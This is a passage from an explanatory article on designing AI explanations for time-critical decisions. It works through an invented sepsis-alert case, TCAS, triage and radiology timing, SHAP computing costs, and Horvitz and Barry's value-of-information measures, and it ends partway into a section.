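# Designing AI explanations for high-stakes decisions made under time limits

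## What limited time means for AI explanations

An explanation of an AI output is information shown with the output about why the system gave it. For example, a hospital program might flag a patient as likely to deteriorate, advise a transfer to intensive care, and show that falling blood pressure accounts for most of the warning. The flag and the advice make up the recommendation, while the information about blood pressure is the explanation. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) design such explanations and test what people do with them.

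Some readers of AI explanations, such as engineers looking for a fault in a model or regulators auditing one, can spend days on the job. Doctors, pilots and control-room operators often face time-critical decisions, whose outcomes get worse the longer they are delayed, and may have only seconds or minutes to do everything, including read the explanation. Many of them also work under time pressure, meaning that they have, or feel they have, less time than the task needs. An explanation is useful for a decision only if the person can read and check it before the decision is due.

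### An emergency doctor with 90 seconds

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by a faulty response to infection. In septic shock, its most severe form, the circulation also fails. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* (2025) puts the death rate from septic shock as high as 45%.

In this invented example, an emergency doctor with a full department is treating a man of 58 who has had a seizure. His pulse is 118, his temperature is 37.9 °C and he is breathing 24 times a minute. His blood pressure is normal. His blood lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, is 3.4 mmol/L, well above the usual limit of about 2. An AI system that monitors the hospital's records raises a sepsis alert with a score of 78 out of 100 and recommends blood cultures and antibiotics at once. The doctor has 90 seconds to decide whether to act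 on the alert before an ambulance brings her next patient. A seizure alone can raise all four abnormal readings, but so can an infection, which can also cause a seizure.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's adult guidelines (2026) recommend giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour, when sepsis is probable or definite. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest investigating rapidly and giving the drugs within three hours if the concern persists. Where infection is unlikely, they suggest withholding the drugs and monitoring the patient. The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for all of these time limits as very low. The doctor has to decide which description fits the man, and she has only 90 seconds because other patients are waiting, although the guidelines would allow her longer.

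Such alerts are already in use. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an early-warning system from Johns Hopkins University. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that the system went into its first hospitals in 2023. The university credits it with cutting deaths by nearly 20%, a figure from the system's own developers. The system is meant to alert clinicians before they suspect anything, so a doctor may have no opinion of her own to compare with the recommendation when it arrives.

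### Kinds of explanation

The alert could come with one of several kinds of explanation. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down, such as +21 for lactate, +14 for pulse and −9 for normal blood pressure. SHAP, the best-known method, divides the gap between this patient's score and the model's average score among the inputs. A rule states conditions that are enough for the output, such as "lactate above 3 and pulse above 110", and a small decision tree arranges such conditions as a series of yes-or-no questions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a test for one common type of rule, in which the model must give the same output for at least a chosen share, perhaps 95%, of the cases that meet the conditions. That share doesn't show how many of those patients have sepsis, because it measures only the model's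 outputs.

A point score assigns points to each abnormal reading and adds them up. Many emergency staff know this format from the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), one of the screening tools that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends. An explanation by similar past cases shows earlier patients whose records resemble the current patient's, along with their eventual diagnoses. Highlighting marks the part of an image, or the words in a clinical note, that contributed most to the output; a highlighted image is called a saliency map. Written reasons explain the output in sentences, which the model may generate together with the output or a language model may write afterwards. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, counts both as natural-language explanations.

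Most of these examples are local explanations, which give the reasons for one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance that lactate counts for more than any other input across all patients. The doctor can learn this in training and keep the 90 seconds for her patient. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that most explanation methods for AI that reads tissue slides are also local, and that they apply a separate procedure to a model after its training.

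Some models, such as a point score or a small decision tree, need no separate explanation because a doctor can follow the sums or branches herself. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls these models self-interpretable. An opaque model, such as a large neural network, needs a second program to explain it by probing or imitating it. The literature calls the result a post-hoc explanation. A decision tree can be either the model itself or a simplified copy that explains an opaque model.

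The copy may not be faithful, meaning that its explanations may not accurately reflect what the model computed. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post-hoc explanation can never be wholly faithful, since one that matched the model everywhere would make the model superfluous. Even an explanation that agrees with the model's outputs can misstate its reasons. In her example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race, and so give a reason that the first never used. Rudin wants hospitals and courts to use readable models from the start. Other researchers expect such models to be less accurate, but she replies that there is often little or no difference for structured data with meaningful features.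 Vital signs and laboratory results are data of this kind.

### Overreliance and its opposite

With 90 seconds to decide, the doctor needs to know whether to disregard this particular alert, not how the model works in general. With real systems, that question comes up constantly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed, in 227,091 hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system. Most of its alerts were still false, because few patients have sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate test of the same model, 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.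 When counted by individual prediction instead of by patient, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Both samples included patients on the wards, so the proportion of false alerts in an emergency department may differ. In the letter *From AUC to Action*, emergency physician Kshatri (2026) argues that departments should judge such alerts by whether they change care safely, taking into account overtreatment and the burden of alerts.

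Overreliance means following the AI's recommendation when it is wrong. Experiments measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting a recommendation that is right. If the man has no infection and the doctor gives him antibiotics because of the alert, she has over-relied on it. If he has one and she dismisses the alert as another false alarm, she has under-relied on it, and his treatment is delayed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the same two definitions and separates them from trust, which is an attitude, because a person can distrust a system and still follow it. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), it is not known whether experts such as emergency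 doctors behave like lay participants when time is short.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that these definitions judge each decision by its outcome. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the lender was right to rely on the AI in one case and wrong in the other, even though the cases were indistinguishable when the lender decided. Fok and Weld propose asking instead whether the person relied on whichever party, human or AI, was more likely to be correct. This is fairer for judging one doctor on one night. Counting outcomes does less harm when comparing two designs over hundreds of cases, because bad luck affects both.

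Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. In their main example, an AI draws a path through a maze, and a person can check the path much faster than she could solve the maze. They also tabulate 29 earlier results. In five of these, a person and an AI working together with explanations clearly did better than either did alone, and all five used explanations that allowed this kind of checking. A study of sepsis treatment with feature attributions was among the 21 that showed no such gain. But Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

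A doctor who has 90 seconds to respond to a sepsis alert for a man who has had a seizure cannot confirm an infection in that time. Blood cultures usually take many hours to grow, and nothing on the screen can prove that he has one. An explanation may still expose a flaw in the alert. If it shows that lactate contributed most to the high score, the doctor can recognize that the seizure could have raised his lactate and give the alert less weight. She could still be wrong, because a recommendation can be right even when the reason for it is bad, and the man may also have an infection.

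Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Faithfulness hardly matters in the maze, because the person can see whether the line reaches the exit. But the doctor's correction depends on it. If the explanation attributes the alert to lactate when the model relied mainly on age and medical history, she discounts the alert for a reason that had little to do with it.

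### Time constraints as a hypothesis

The idea that the time available should shape the explanation goes back at least to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Researchers then had little agreement on what made a model interpretable or how to measure it. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. For other systems, they suggested that the explanation needed depends on several factors, including whether the user wants to understand the whole model or a particular decision, what the designers failed to specify and how serious that gap is, and the user's expertise. They also included time constraints: "How long can the user afford to spend to understand the explanation?"

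A person making a decision at the bedside, or while an industrial plant is running, must understand the explanation quickly, while a scientist exploring a large biological data set may have hours or days. In this respect, a doctor preventing an error at the bedside resembles a moderator removing abusive posts from social media, since each judges one case in a fairly short time.

Doshi-Velez and Kim offered all of this as a hypothesis and proposed a way to test it. Researchers would build a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, record how well people performed with each combination, and use statistics to find the factors behind the results. Collecting this data from working doctors would be expensive, so they proposed cheaper experiments in which lay people do simplified tasks and the researcher isolates one factor at a time, such as severe time constraints.

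Some later writers treated the matter as settled. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) states that a quick decision requires a simple and fast explanation. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field's open problems, repeats the contrast between plant and science and adds that the computer must produce the explanation promptly. Both cite earlier papers for this claim, which is plausible. But a designer also needs to know how many seconds the user has and which details to leave out.

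### Short explanations and complete ones

The hard part is choosing which details to include. A shorter explanation is quicker to read but leaves out more of what the model did, and a longer one may go unread. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a short American weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which contains an instruction and a two-word reason but doesn't explain why forecasters issued it. They consider this appropriate because a wide public has to understand the alert and act on it. They add that a little more information may help where people have learned to ignore warnings after false alarms. A doctor who sees two dozen false sepsis alerts for each true one is in a similar position.

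Suppose the model in the example uses 40 inputs. A chart of all 40 attributions would be the most complete explanation, but the doctor would not have time to read it. A line with the top three, "lactate, pulse, breathing rate", takes a few seconds to read and is enough to make her think of the seizure. But suppose the next two inputs were a recent urinary catheter and an abnormal urine test. Both point towards infection, and a seizure would not explain either. The short line would then have led her to reject an alert she should have followed.

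An explanation can also be quick to read but contain almost no information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph, one for the evidence that it depicts a Siberian husky and the other for the evidence that it depicts a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, so a reader can take in either one at a glance but can't tell from it why the model preferred one label to the other.

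Experienced users can take in an explanation faster. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a user's expertise affects her cognitive chunks, the groups of details she holds in mind as single units. An emergency doctor may recognize a fast pulse, fast breathing and high lactate after a seizure as one familiar picture, while a student sees three separate numbers. Even the doctor cannot spend all of her 90 seconds on the explanation, because she also has to look at the man, open his chart and enter an order. The seconds left for reading and checking are the explanation's time budget, and the choice between three inputs and 40 depends on that budget.

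## Working out how many seconds the explanation can have

The time available for an explanation depends first on what limits the time for the whole decision. Some decisions have a fixed deadline, after which they are useless. Others have no deadline, but the outcome gets worse with every minute of delay. In a queue, spending more time on one case leaves less for the others.

The doctor with the sepsis alert faces all three limits. Sepsis worsens with delay, her full department has a queue of patients, and the approaching ambulance sets the 90-second deadline.

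### Fixed deadlines

Pilots face a fixed deadline when another aircraft is on a collision course. US airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which uses hand-written rules, not machine learning. Like users of an AI system, though, pilots have to act on a machine's advice or reject it. According to a 2011 booklet from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, TCAS divides the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which they are closing to get the seconds left until they are nearest to each other. With 20 to 48 seconds left, depending on altitude, it issues a traffic advisory, a warning to look for the other aircraft. With 15 to 35 seconds left, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb". FAA slides from 2024 give the same thresholds.

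The aircraft needs most of those seconds for the manoeuvre itself. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how TCAS compares possible manoeuvres, assuming that the pilot will respond five seconds after the first instruction and two and a half seconds after any later change. A pilot who spent eight seconds on an explanation before responding to the first instruction would start three seconds late and could end up closer to the other aircraft than TCAS had calculated.

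TCAS gives no reason with the spoken instruction. Pilots get some of the relevant information earlier, because the traffic advisory usually comes 10 to 15 seconds before the instruction and a display shows them where the other aircraft is. They learn about the alert thresholds and the system's limitations in the classroom. A designer who faces a fixed deadline can likewise present part of an AI explanation earlier, when the user has time to read it.

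Five seconds is a design value, and pilots do not always meet it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, checked radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that pilots often flew the instructions incorrectly. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports from this research that over 12 months pilots followed 38% of the instructions correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases.

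Slow reactions are only one possible cause. The FAA attributes most cases of no response to pilots already seeing the other aircraft or landing on parallel runways in good visibility. Wording also matters, because someone with five seconds to respond has no time to work out what an ambiguous phrase means. The FAA traces some of the opposite responses to the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the reverse, and newer versions announce "Level off, level off" instead.

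### Outcomes that worsen with delay

Trauma teams have a less strict time limit. *The effect of a clock's presence on trauma resuscitation times* describes the "golden hour", the principle that treatment does most for survival in the first hour after an injury. Nothing changes abruptly at the sixtieth minute. A team could therefore spend 20 seconds on an explanation, which a pilot could not, but this is worthwhile only if the improvement in the decision helps the patient more than the delay harms them.

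Hospitals can measure these times unusually well because many film their resuscitations. For *The pace of a trauma resuscitation*, two researchers watched recordings from a Dutch hospital and timed how long the team leader took to announce a treatment plan, how long each procedure lasted and how long the patient stayed in the room. The time to the announced plan matters most to a designer, since an explanation that appears later cannot affect the plan. In *The Effect of Availability of Manpower on Trauma Resuscitation Times*, at least two observers timed the first ten videos independently and compared their results, so that they all started and stopped the clock at the same events. Video timed this way is more reliable than memory or a workload estimate, but it records a decision only when someone says it aloud, and the leader may have decided a minute earlier.

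Recordings also show when a team is waiting. Staff at a children's trauma centre noticed a significant amount of idle time in their recordings, according to *Established Time Goals Can Increase the Efficiency of Trauma Resuscitation*. If the leader reads an explanation while she waits for an X-ray, the reading doesn't delay the patient's care. A designer therefore needs to know when the pauses occur, because the total length of a resuscitation is a poor guide to how much time the leader has to read.

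### Queues

In an emergency department, a triage nurse decides how urgently each new patient needs to be seen. *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* (2025) reports an average assessment time of 1.41 minutes, or about 85 seconds, close to the invented doctor's 90. It also cites averages of 2.6, 4.1 and 5.9 minutes from other research, and concludes that an accurate assessment should take two to five minutes. These averages vary fourfold, which is too much for a designer to borrow a figure from another hospital. Some of the variation may come from differences in when the observers started and stopped timing.

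Each method of timing has a weakness. For *Time Cost of Standardized Nursing Screens in the Emergency Department*, researchers watched consenting nurses perform triage at a US teaching hospital, and the nurses may have worked faster or more carefully because they were being watched. System logs avoid that problem but record only when someone uses the system. In *Waiting for Triage*, Houston, Sanchez and colleagues (2014) point out that most hospitals record the start of triage as the patient's arrival. They put an observer at the entrance of one department and found that 7,795 of 50,576 patients (15.4%) had first waited for triage, a delay that such records miss. Logs of an AI alert can also mislead, because the time between opening the alert and entering an order may include a phone call, and the clinician may not have spent any of it on the explanation.

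The best-known figure for radiologists is a workload estimate. In *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging*, McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) calculated that a radiologist at their hospital, the Mayo Clinic, had to interpret one image every three to four seconds. They divided the number of images in 1.5 million CT and MRI examinations from 1999 to 2010 among the radiologists on duty, assuming eight-hour days, rather than timing anyone. The rate rose over that period from 2.9 images a minute to 16.1, or from one every 21 seconds to one every 3.7. In an earlier abstract, *The Effect of Increasing Imaging Volumes on Radiologist Fatigue*, the same team wrongly converted 16.1 images a minute to one every two to three seconds.

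The time per examination, calculated from the same totals, hardly changed. An average examination had about 110 images in 1999 and 640 in 2010, so at the rates above, a radiologist had about 38 minutes per examination at the start of the period and 40 at the end. If every image has its own explanation, each one has to fit within the less than four seconds available for that image, while a single explanation for the whole examination can use part of the 40 minutes.

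Even the 40 minutes are an upper limit, because they include everything else a radiologist does at work. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations* (2024) cites an estimate that other duties and switching between tasks can take up to half of the working day. Its own reading times are radiologists' survey estimates, which are weaker evidence than observed times. Official workload units can't replace observed times either. *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* (2025) notes that these units ignore the number of slices in a scan, and that the actual time per scan varies widely. Staffing rules state what should happen; for example, *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* (2025) calls for 1.5 hours of a radiologist's work for each hour that an MRI room is in use.

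A queue limits the total time but leaves the person some freedom to divide it. Suppose the emergency doctor gets 30 alerts in a shift and can spare an average of 16 seconds for each explanation, or eight minutes in total. If the system showed explanations for only the ten most doubtful alerts, she could spend 48 seconds on each, unless an ambulance was about to arrive. People may divide the time badly if left to do it themselves. *Computed tomographic colonography* (2019), which concerns CT scans of the colon, describes the temptation to hurry through the last few scans of a session, although reading such complex images faster commonly reduces accuracy.

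### The 16 seconds left for the explanation

In the sepsis example, the 90 seconds begin when the man's latest results reach the system and end when the ambulance arrives. The case and its figures are invented.

| Step | Seconds | Seconds remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The system computes the score and the explanation | 4 | 86 |
| The doctor notices the alert and opens it | 10 | 76 |
| She looks at the patient's own data | 45 | 31 |
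| She enters the order | 15 | 16 |

The explanation can have 16 seconds, less than a fifth of the time the doctor seemed to have. How much she can read and check in that time depends on the explanation's format. A hospital could get the first and last of the four figures from system logs. It would have to watch doctors at work to get the middle two, because a log can't show whether a doctor with a chart open is reading it.

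Taking more seconds from the largest item, the patient's own data, would defeat the explanation's purpose, because the doctor checks the explanation against those data. An explanation that names lactate as the main reason for the alert helps her only if she has also read that the man had a seizure. The two tasks can overlap a little. If the explanation shows the lactate value and the time of the test, she doesn't need to look them up in the chart.

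### Why averages mislead

The steps in the table take longer in some cases than in others, so the 16 seconds left for the explanation is only an average. Suppose the four steps have standard deviations of 1, 3, 6 and 4 seconds. If they vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, their total has a standard deviation of about 8 seconds. An explanation that takes the full 16 seconds would fit in only half of all cases. To fit in nine cases out of ten, an explanation can take only about 6 seconds (16 minus 1.28 standard deviations).

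Even that is optimistic, because the steps do not vary independently. In a crowded department, the computer is slower and the doctor takes longer to notice the alert, find the chart and enter the order. If the four steps always ran late together, the standard deviation of the total would be 14 seconds, and no explanation would be short enough to fit in nine cases out of ten. A designer should therefore time the whole sequence on many real occasions and base the explanation's time budget on the slow ones.

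Real triage times vary even more than these invented ones. *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* has a standard deviation of 64 seconds around its average of 85 seconds. Models of pilots have a similar problem. Londner and Moss warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that simulations which treat all encounters alike can underestimate the collision risk when the pilot is unlikely to respond. They used radar recordings to build a model in which the pilot's response depends on the circumstances of the encounter.

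Interruptions alone can take up nearly all the time left for an explanation. Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018), in *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, observed 118 triage interviews and found that 57% were interrupted, most often by other nurses. In two thirds of cases the triage nurse stopped the assessment to deal with the interruption, and interruptions took up 17% of the time in the interviews where they occurred. If the doctor lost the same share of her 90 seconds, she would lose 15 and have one second left for the explanation. These figures come from nurses at triage and may not hold for a doctor responding to an alert, but they are a reason to plan for interruptions.

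How often people are interrupted depends on the kind of work they do as well as where they do it. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) contrasts radiologists who read screening images in uninterrupted batches with those whose diagnostic work stops whenever an urgent stroke or trauma scan arrives. An explanation that suits the first group could be too long for the second, even for the same kind of image.

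An explanation has to work in the busiest hour, when people also make more mistakes and most need the help. The nurses in the 2025 triage research made more errors on the crowded evening shift than on the quieter night shift. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* (2026) found that emergency physicians with more patients were less likely to order most kinds of scan, even after adjusting for the patients' age, main complaint and urgency. Some of the skipped scans may have been unnecessary, but a doctor with many patients may still have less independent evidence to check an alert against, as well as less time to check it.

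### The computing time of exact attributions

The first four seconds in the table are for the machine. Some explanation methods need more of that time than others, and SHAP can be very slow. It uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members. To explain a score, SHAP measures how much each input changes the score when the model already has some of the other inputs, then averages over all possible combinations of those others.

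For example, a version of the sepsis model with only two inputs, lactate and pulse, gives the average patient's score of 43 when both are hidden. It gives 62 with lactate alone, 55 with pulse alone, and 78 with both. Lactate adds 19 points when it comes first (62 − 43) and 23 when it comes after pulse (78 − 55), so its Shapley value is the average, 21. Pulse adds 12 points when it comes first and 16 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 14. The two values add up to 35, the full difference between 43 and 78.

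For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The fraction and the binomial term give each set size the same total weight.

The two-input example needed four scores because each input was either known or hidden. Each additional input doubles that number, so an exact calculation for n inputs can need 2^n evaluations of the model. With 20 inputs, that is 1,048,576 evaluations, which take about 17.5 minutes if run one after another at one millisecond each. At the same speed, the sepsis model in the example, which uses 40 inputs, would take about 35 years.

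Most models can't accept a record with a missing lactate value, so the program has to fill one in. One method substitutes a fixed typical value. Another tries the values of many other patients and averages the results, which multiplies the number of evaluations again. These methods can give different attributions for the same patient, and researchers disagree about which is right. They measure the error of a faster calculation against one chosen definition of the correct attribution.

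### Faster calculations and their errors

Sampling methods evaluate only some of the combinations. The most popular, KernelSHAP, hides random sets of inputs, records the scores, and finds the attributions that best reproduce those scores while adding up to the full gap. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested KernelSHAP on census, news and bankruptcy data with 12 to 96 inputs. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations to match the accuracy of the paper's own method, which was close to the true values but not exact. An improved form of another sampling method needed only 200 to 500. At one millisecond each, 2,000 evaluations take two seconds, which fits within the machine's four seconds.

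Sampling adds random error, and halving that error takes roughly four times as many evaluations. Small errors can matter when the screen has room for only a few reasons. Suppose the true attribution is +6 for the man's breathing rate and +5 for a recent urinary catheter. An error of one or two points could change which of them appears last in a list of three, and only the catheter suggests an infection. The doctor might see a different reason each time the explanation is run, even with the same model and unchanged patient data.

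Many models for vital signs and laboratory results consist of hundreds of decision trees, and some algorithms use this structure to reduce the work of explaining them. A tree with a depth of five checks at most five inputs to reach a result, so most combinations of hidden inputs make no difference to it. TreeSHAP is the best-known of these algorithms, and its work grows with the number of trees, the number of end points in each tree and the square of the tree's depth. With 500 trees, 32 end points per tree and a depth of five, it takes about 400,000 simple steps. Running the same model on every combination of 20 inputs would take about 2.6 billion. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but its answer depends on how it fills in the hidden inputs. Jethani and colleagues warn that shortcuts designed for one kind of model often introduce bias and give the designer little choice about how to fill in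 those inputs.

FastSHAP does most of the computation before the patient arrives, by training a second neural network to output all the attributions in one pass. During training, the program hides random sets of inputs and measures how much the model's score changes from its starting value when the model sees the rest. It then adjusts the second network to reduce the error between that change and the sum of the visible inputs' attributions. Jethani and colleagues prove that a network that minimized this error would output the exact Shapley values. Training doesn't require computing those values in advance, which would take too long.

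The gain is largest for images. Jethani and colleagues divided each picture into 196 patches and timed several methods on 1,000 pictures, using one graphics processor. They could not calculate the true Shapley values because 196 patches have too many combinations, so they tested whether the patches each method rated as important affected the classification. The table gives their results for photographs from ten categories, with accuracy averaged over different amounts of the picture.

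| Method | Time per image | Accuracy with the important patches hidden (lower is better) | Accuracy with the important patches shown (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 milliseconds | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| GradCAM, a common saliency map | 18 milliseconds | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| DeepSHAP, a shortcut for neural networks | 0.36 seconds | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP with a trained model for hidden patches | 35 seconds | 0.61 | 0.82 |
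| KernelSHAP | 65 seconds | 0.68 | 0.77 |

A doctor with 90 seconds could not wait for either version of KernelSHAP. FastSHAP was 16 milliseconds faster than GradCAM, but this makes no practical difference because both would seem instantaneous to her. FastSHAP also did better on both tests, but it needed between 2.4 and 11.6 hours of training, depending on the image dataset, while GradCAM was ready to use. The timings come from hardware that is now several generations old, and current processors would shorten all of them.

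Unlike a sampling method, a trained network gives the same attributions every time it sees the same patient, so repeating the calculation won't reveal an error. It may also be least accurate for patients unlike those in its training data. When the hospital updates the sepsis model, it has to retrain the explaining network too, or the doctor will read reasons that apply to the old model.

### Written explanations and waiting time

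The delay in getting an explanation from a language model comes mainly from the wait before the first word appears and the time the model takes to produce the rest. Models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model produces 80 tokens a second after a wait of 0.7 seconds. An explanation of 60 words, or about 80 tokens, would be complete after 1.7 seconds. The doctor, reading four words a second, would need 15 seconds to read it. If the words appear as the model produces them, she can start reading after 0.7 seconds, and the delay takes only those 0.7 seconds of her available time because the model produces words faster than she reads them.

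Before answering, many current models write out reasoning that the user doesn't see. If the model in this example wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the doctor would wait another 12.5 seconds for the first word and have only about three of her 16 seconds left. A designer can limit the hidden reasoning or choose a model that answers directly, but then has to test whether the explanations get worse. The waiting time also varies with server load, so the budget should use the waiting time at the busiest hour, as it does for the human steps.

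The system can also compute the explanation while the doctor is doing something else. The example subtracts the full four seconds of computing from her time because it assumes that the score and the explanation arrive together. If the system sent the alert as soon as it had the score, it could compute the explanation during the ten seconds she takes to notice and open the alert. This would recover most of the four seconds and leave almost 20 for the explanation. Similarly, she wouldn't have to wait for a language model's 12.5 seconds of reasoning if the explanation appeared only after she had looked at the patient's own data.

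## Deciding whether an explanation is worth the delay

An explanation can be short enough to read in the doctor's 16 seconds and still waste them. If she reads it and then does what she would have done anyway, the man with the seizure gains nothing and her next patient waits longer. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) shows how to weigh the benefit of extra information against the time it takes to read. Horvitz and Barry developed the theory for the engineers at Mission Control in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines.

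When one of the Shuttle's engines developed a fault during a burn (a planned firing), an engineer had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping before it reached its target speed could force it to ditch in the ocean. The computer already had every sensor reading, so it could easily display one more. But the engineer needed time to read it, and a crowded screen could confuse her.

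Horvitz and Barry wanted to know which readings to display. Designers of AI explanations face the same problem, because an explanation also shows a person part of the evidence behind a recommendation.

### Utility and delay

The calculation starts by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. The utility depends on the action A, the true state of affairs H and the delay t before anyone acts. Since nobody knows the true state for certain, the expected utility of an action weights each possible state by its probability, given the evidence E:

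$$EU(A,t)=\sum_{j} p(H_j \mid E)\,u(A,H_j,t)$$

The sepsis example has two actions and two states. The utilities below ignore delay for now and, like everything else about this patient, are invented.

| | He has sepsis | He does not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 100 | 80 |
| Withhold treatment | 20 | 100 |

Suppose a correct decision has a utility of 100, giving unnecessary antibiotics reduces that by 20, and missing a case of sepsis reduces it by 80. If the alert alone implies a 60% risk of sepsis, treating has an expected utility of 92 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80) and withholding treatment has one of 52 (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100), so the doctor should treat. With these utilities, treating is the better choice whenever the risk is above 20%.

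### The value of revealing one more fact

Now suppose the man's blood sat in its tube for two hours before the laboratory tested it. Blood cells keep producing lactate in the tube, so the reading of 3.4 is too high. All the evidence in the hospital's records, including the spoiled sample, implies a risk of only 10%. At that risk, treating is worth 82 and withholding treatment is worth 92.

Horvitz and Barry define the expected value of revealed information (EVRI) by comparing two decisions. One is the best action for someone who sees only the evidence E. The other is the best action for someone who also sees the extra item e. The computer judges both actions by all the evidence it has:

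$$EVRI = eu[A^{*}(E+e)] - eu[A^{*}(E)]$$

Here A\* is the best action given the evidence in brackets, and eu is its expected utility given all the evidence. Without the note about the sample, the doctor treats, and eu is 82. With the note, she withholds treatment, and eu is 92, so revealing that the sample is spoiled raises expected utility by 10 units.

If the best action doesn't change, EVRI is zero. Even a fact that lowered the man's risk from 60% to 25% would be of no use to the doctor, because she would still treat him. The value of a fact therefore depends on what she would do without it. If this alert implied a risk of only 14.5%, the rate among patients flagged in one test of the Epic Sepsis Model, she should already withhold treatment, and the note about the sample would be worthless. An explanation could then help her only by pointing to signs of infection.

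### Subtracting the time spent reading

The net expected value of revealing information (NEVRI) makes the same comparison but counts the delay. If t(E) is the time it takes to read the evidence E, then

$$NEVRI = eu[A^{*}(E+e),\,t(E+e)] - eu[A^{*}(E),\,t(E)]$$

In the simplest case, each minute of delay loses the same number of units whatever is wrong with the patient. The table applies two such rates of loss to the 16-second explanation and to a 6-second version that still mentions the spoiled sample.

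| Cost of delay | NEVRI of a 16-second explanation | NEVRI of a 6-second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units a minute | 10 − 5.3 = 4.7 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| 60 units a minute | 10 − 16 = −6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The longer explanation is worth reading as long as each minute of delay loses less than 37.5 units. If each minute loses 60 units, the doctor would do better to act on the alert than to read the longer explanation first, even though the alert is misleading. The shorter explanation would still be worth reading.

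Both figures for the harm of delay are too high for sepsis alone. At 60 units a minute, 80 seconds of delay would do as much harm as leaving a septic patient untreated, yet the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines allow up to an hour even when sepsis is probable. Figures this high make sense only if the delay also harms other people, such as the patient in the ambulance. The full formula lets the harm of delay vary with the action and the patient's condition. If delay harmed only septic patients waiting for antibiotics, the 16 seconds would do this man no harm, because the doctor decides not to treat him, and the explanation would keep its full value of 10.

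Using NEVRI while the doctor waits is somewhat odd, because a computer that can work out that the man's risk is 10% could cancel the alert instead of explaining it. The measure is more useful to a designer, who can apply it to hundreds of past cases with complete records. Horvitz and Barry also suggest using it in advance, to improve a fixed screen layout.

Suppose the explanation would change the best action in one alert out of ten, with a gain of 10 units each time. If the doctor reads it with every alert, the average gain is 1 unit, but the delay loses an average of 5.3 units, at 20 units a minute. The explanation would have to change the action in more than half of all alerts to be worth showing every time. If the system showed it only for the one alert in ten where it mattered, the net gain would be 4.7 units each time, and the other nine alerts would have no delay. A designer can't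 always identify those alerts beforehand, but even a rough filter, such as showing the explanation only when a sample is old or a measurement contradicts the others, may do better than showing it with every alert.

### Readers who make mistakes

NEVRI assumes that the reader draws the right conclusion. A doctor might see the note about the sample but not know that lactate rises in a standing tube. Horvitz and Barry therefore define a third measure, the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), which replaces the best action with the probability of each action the person might take:

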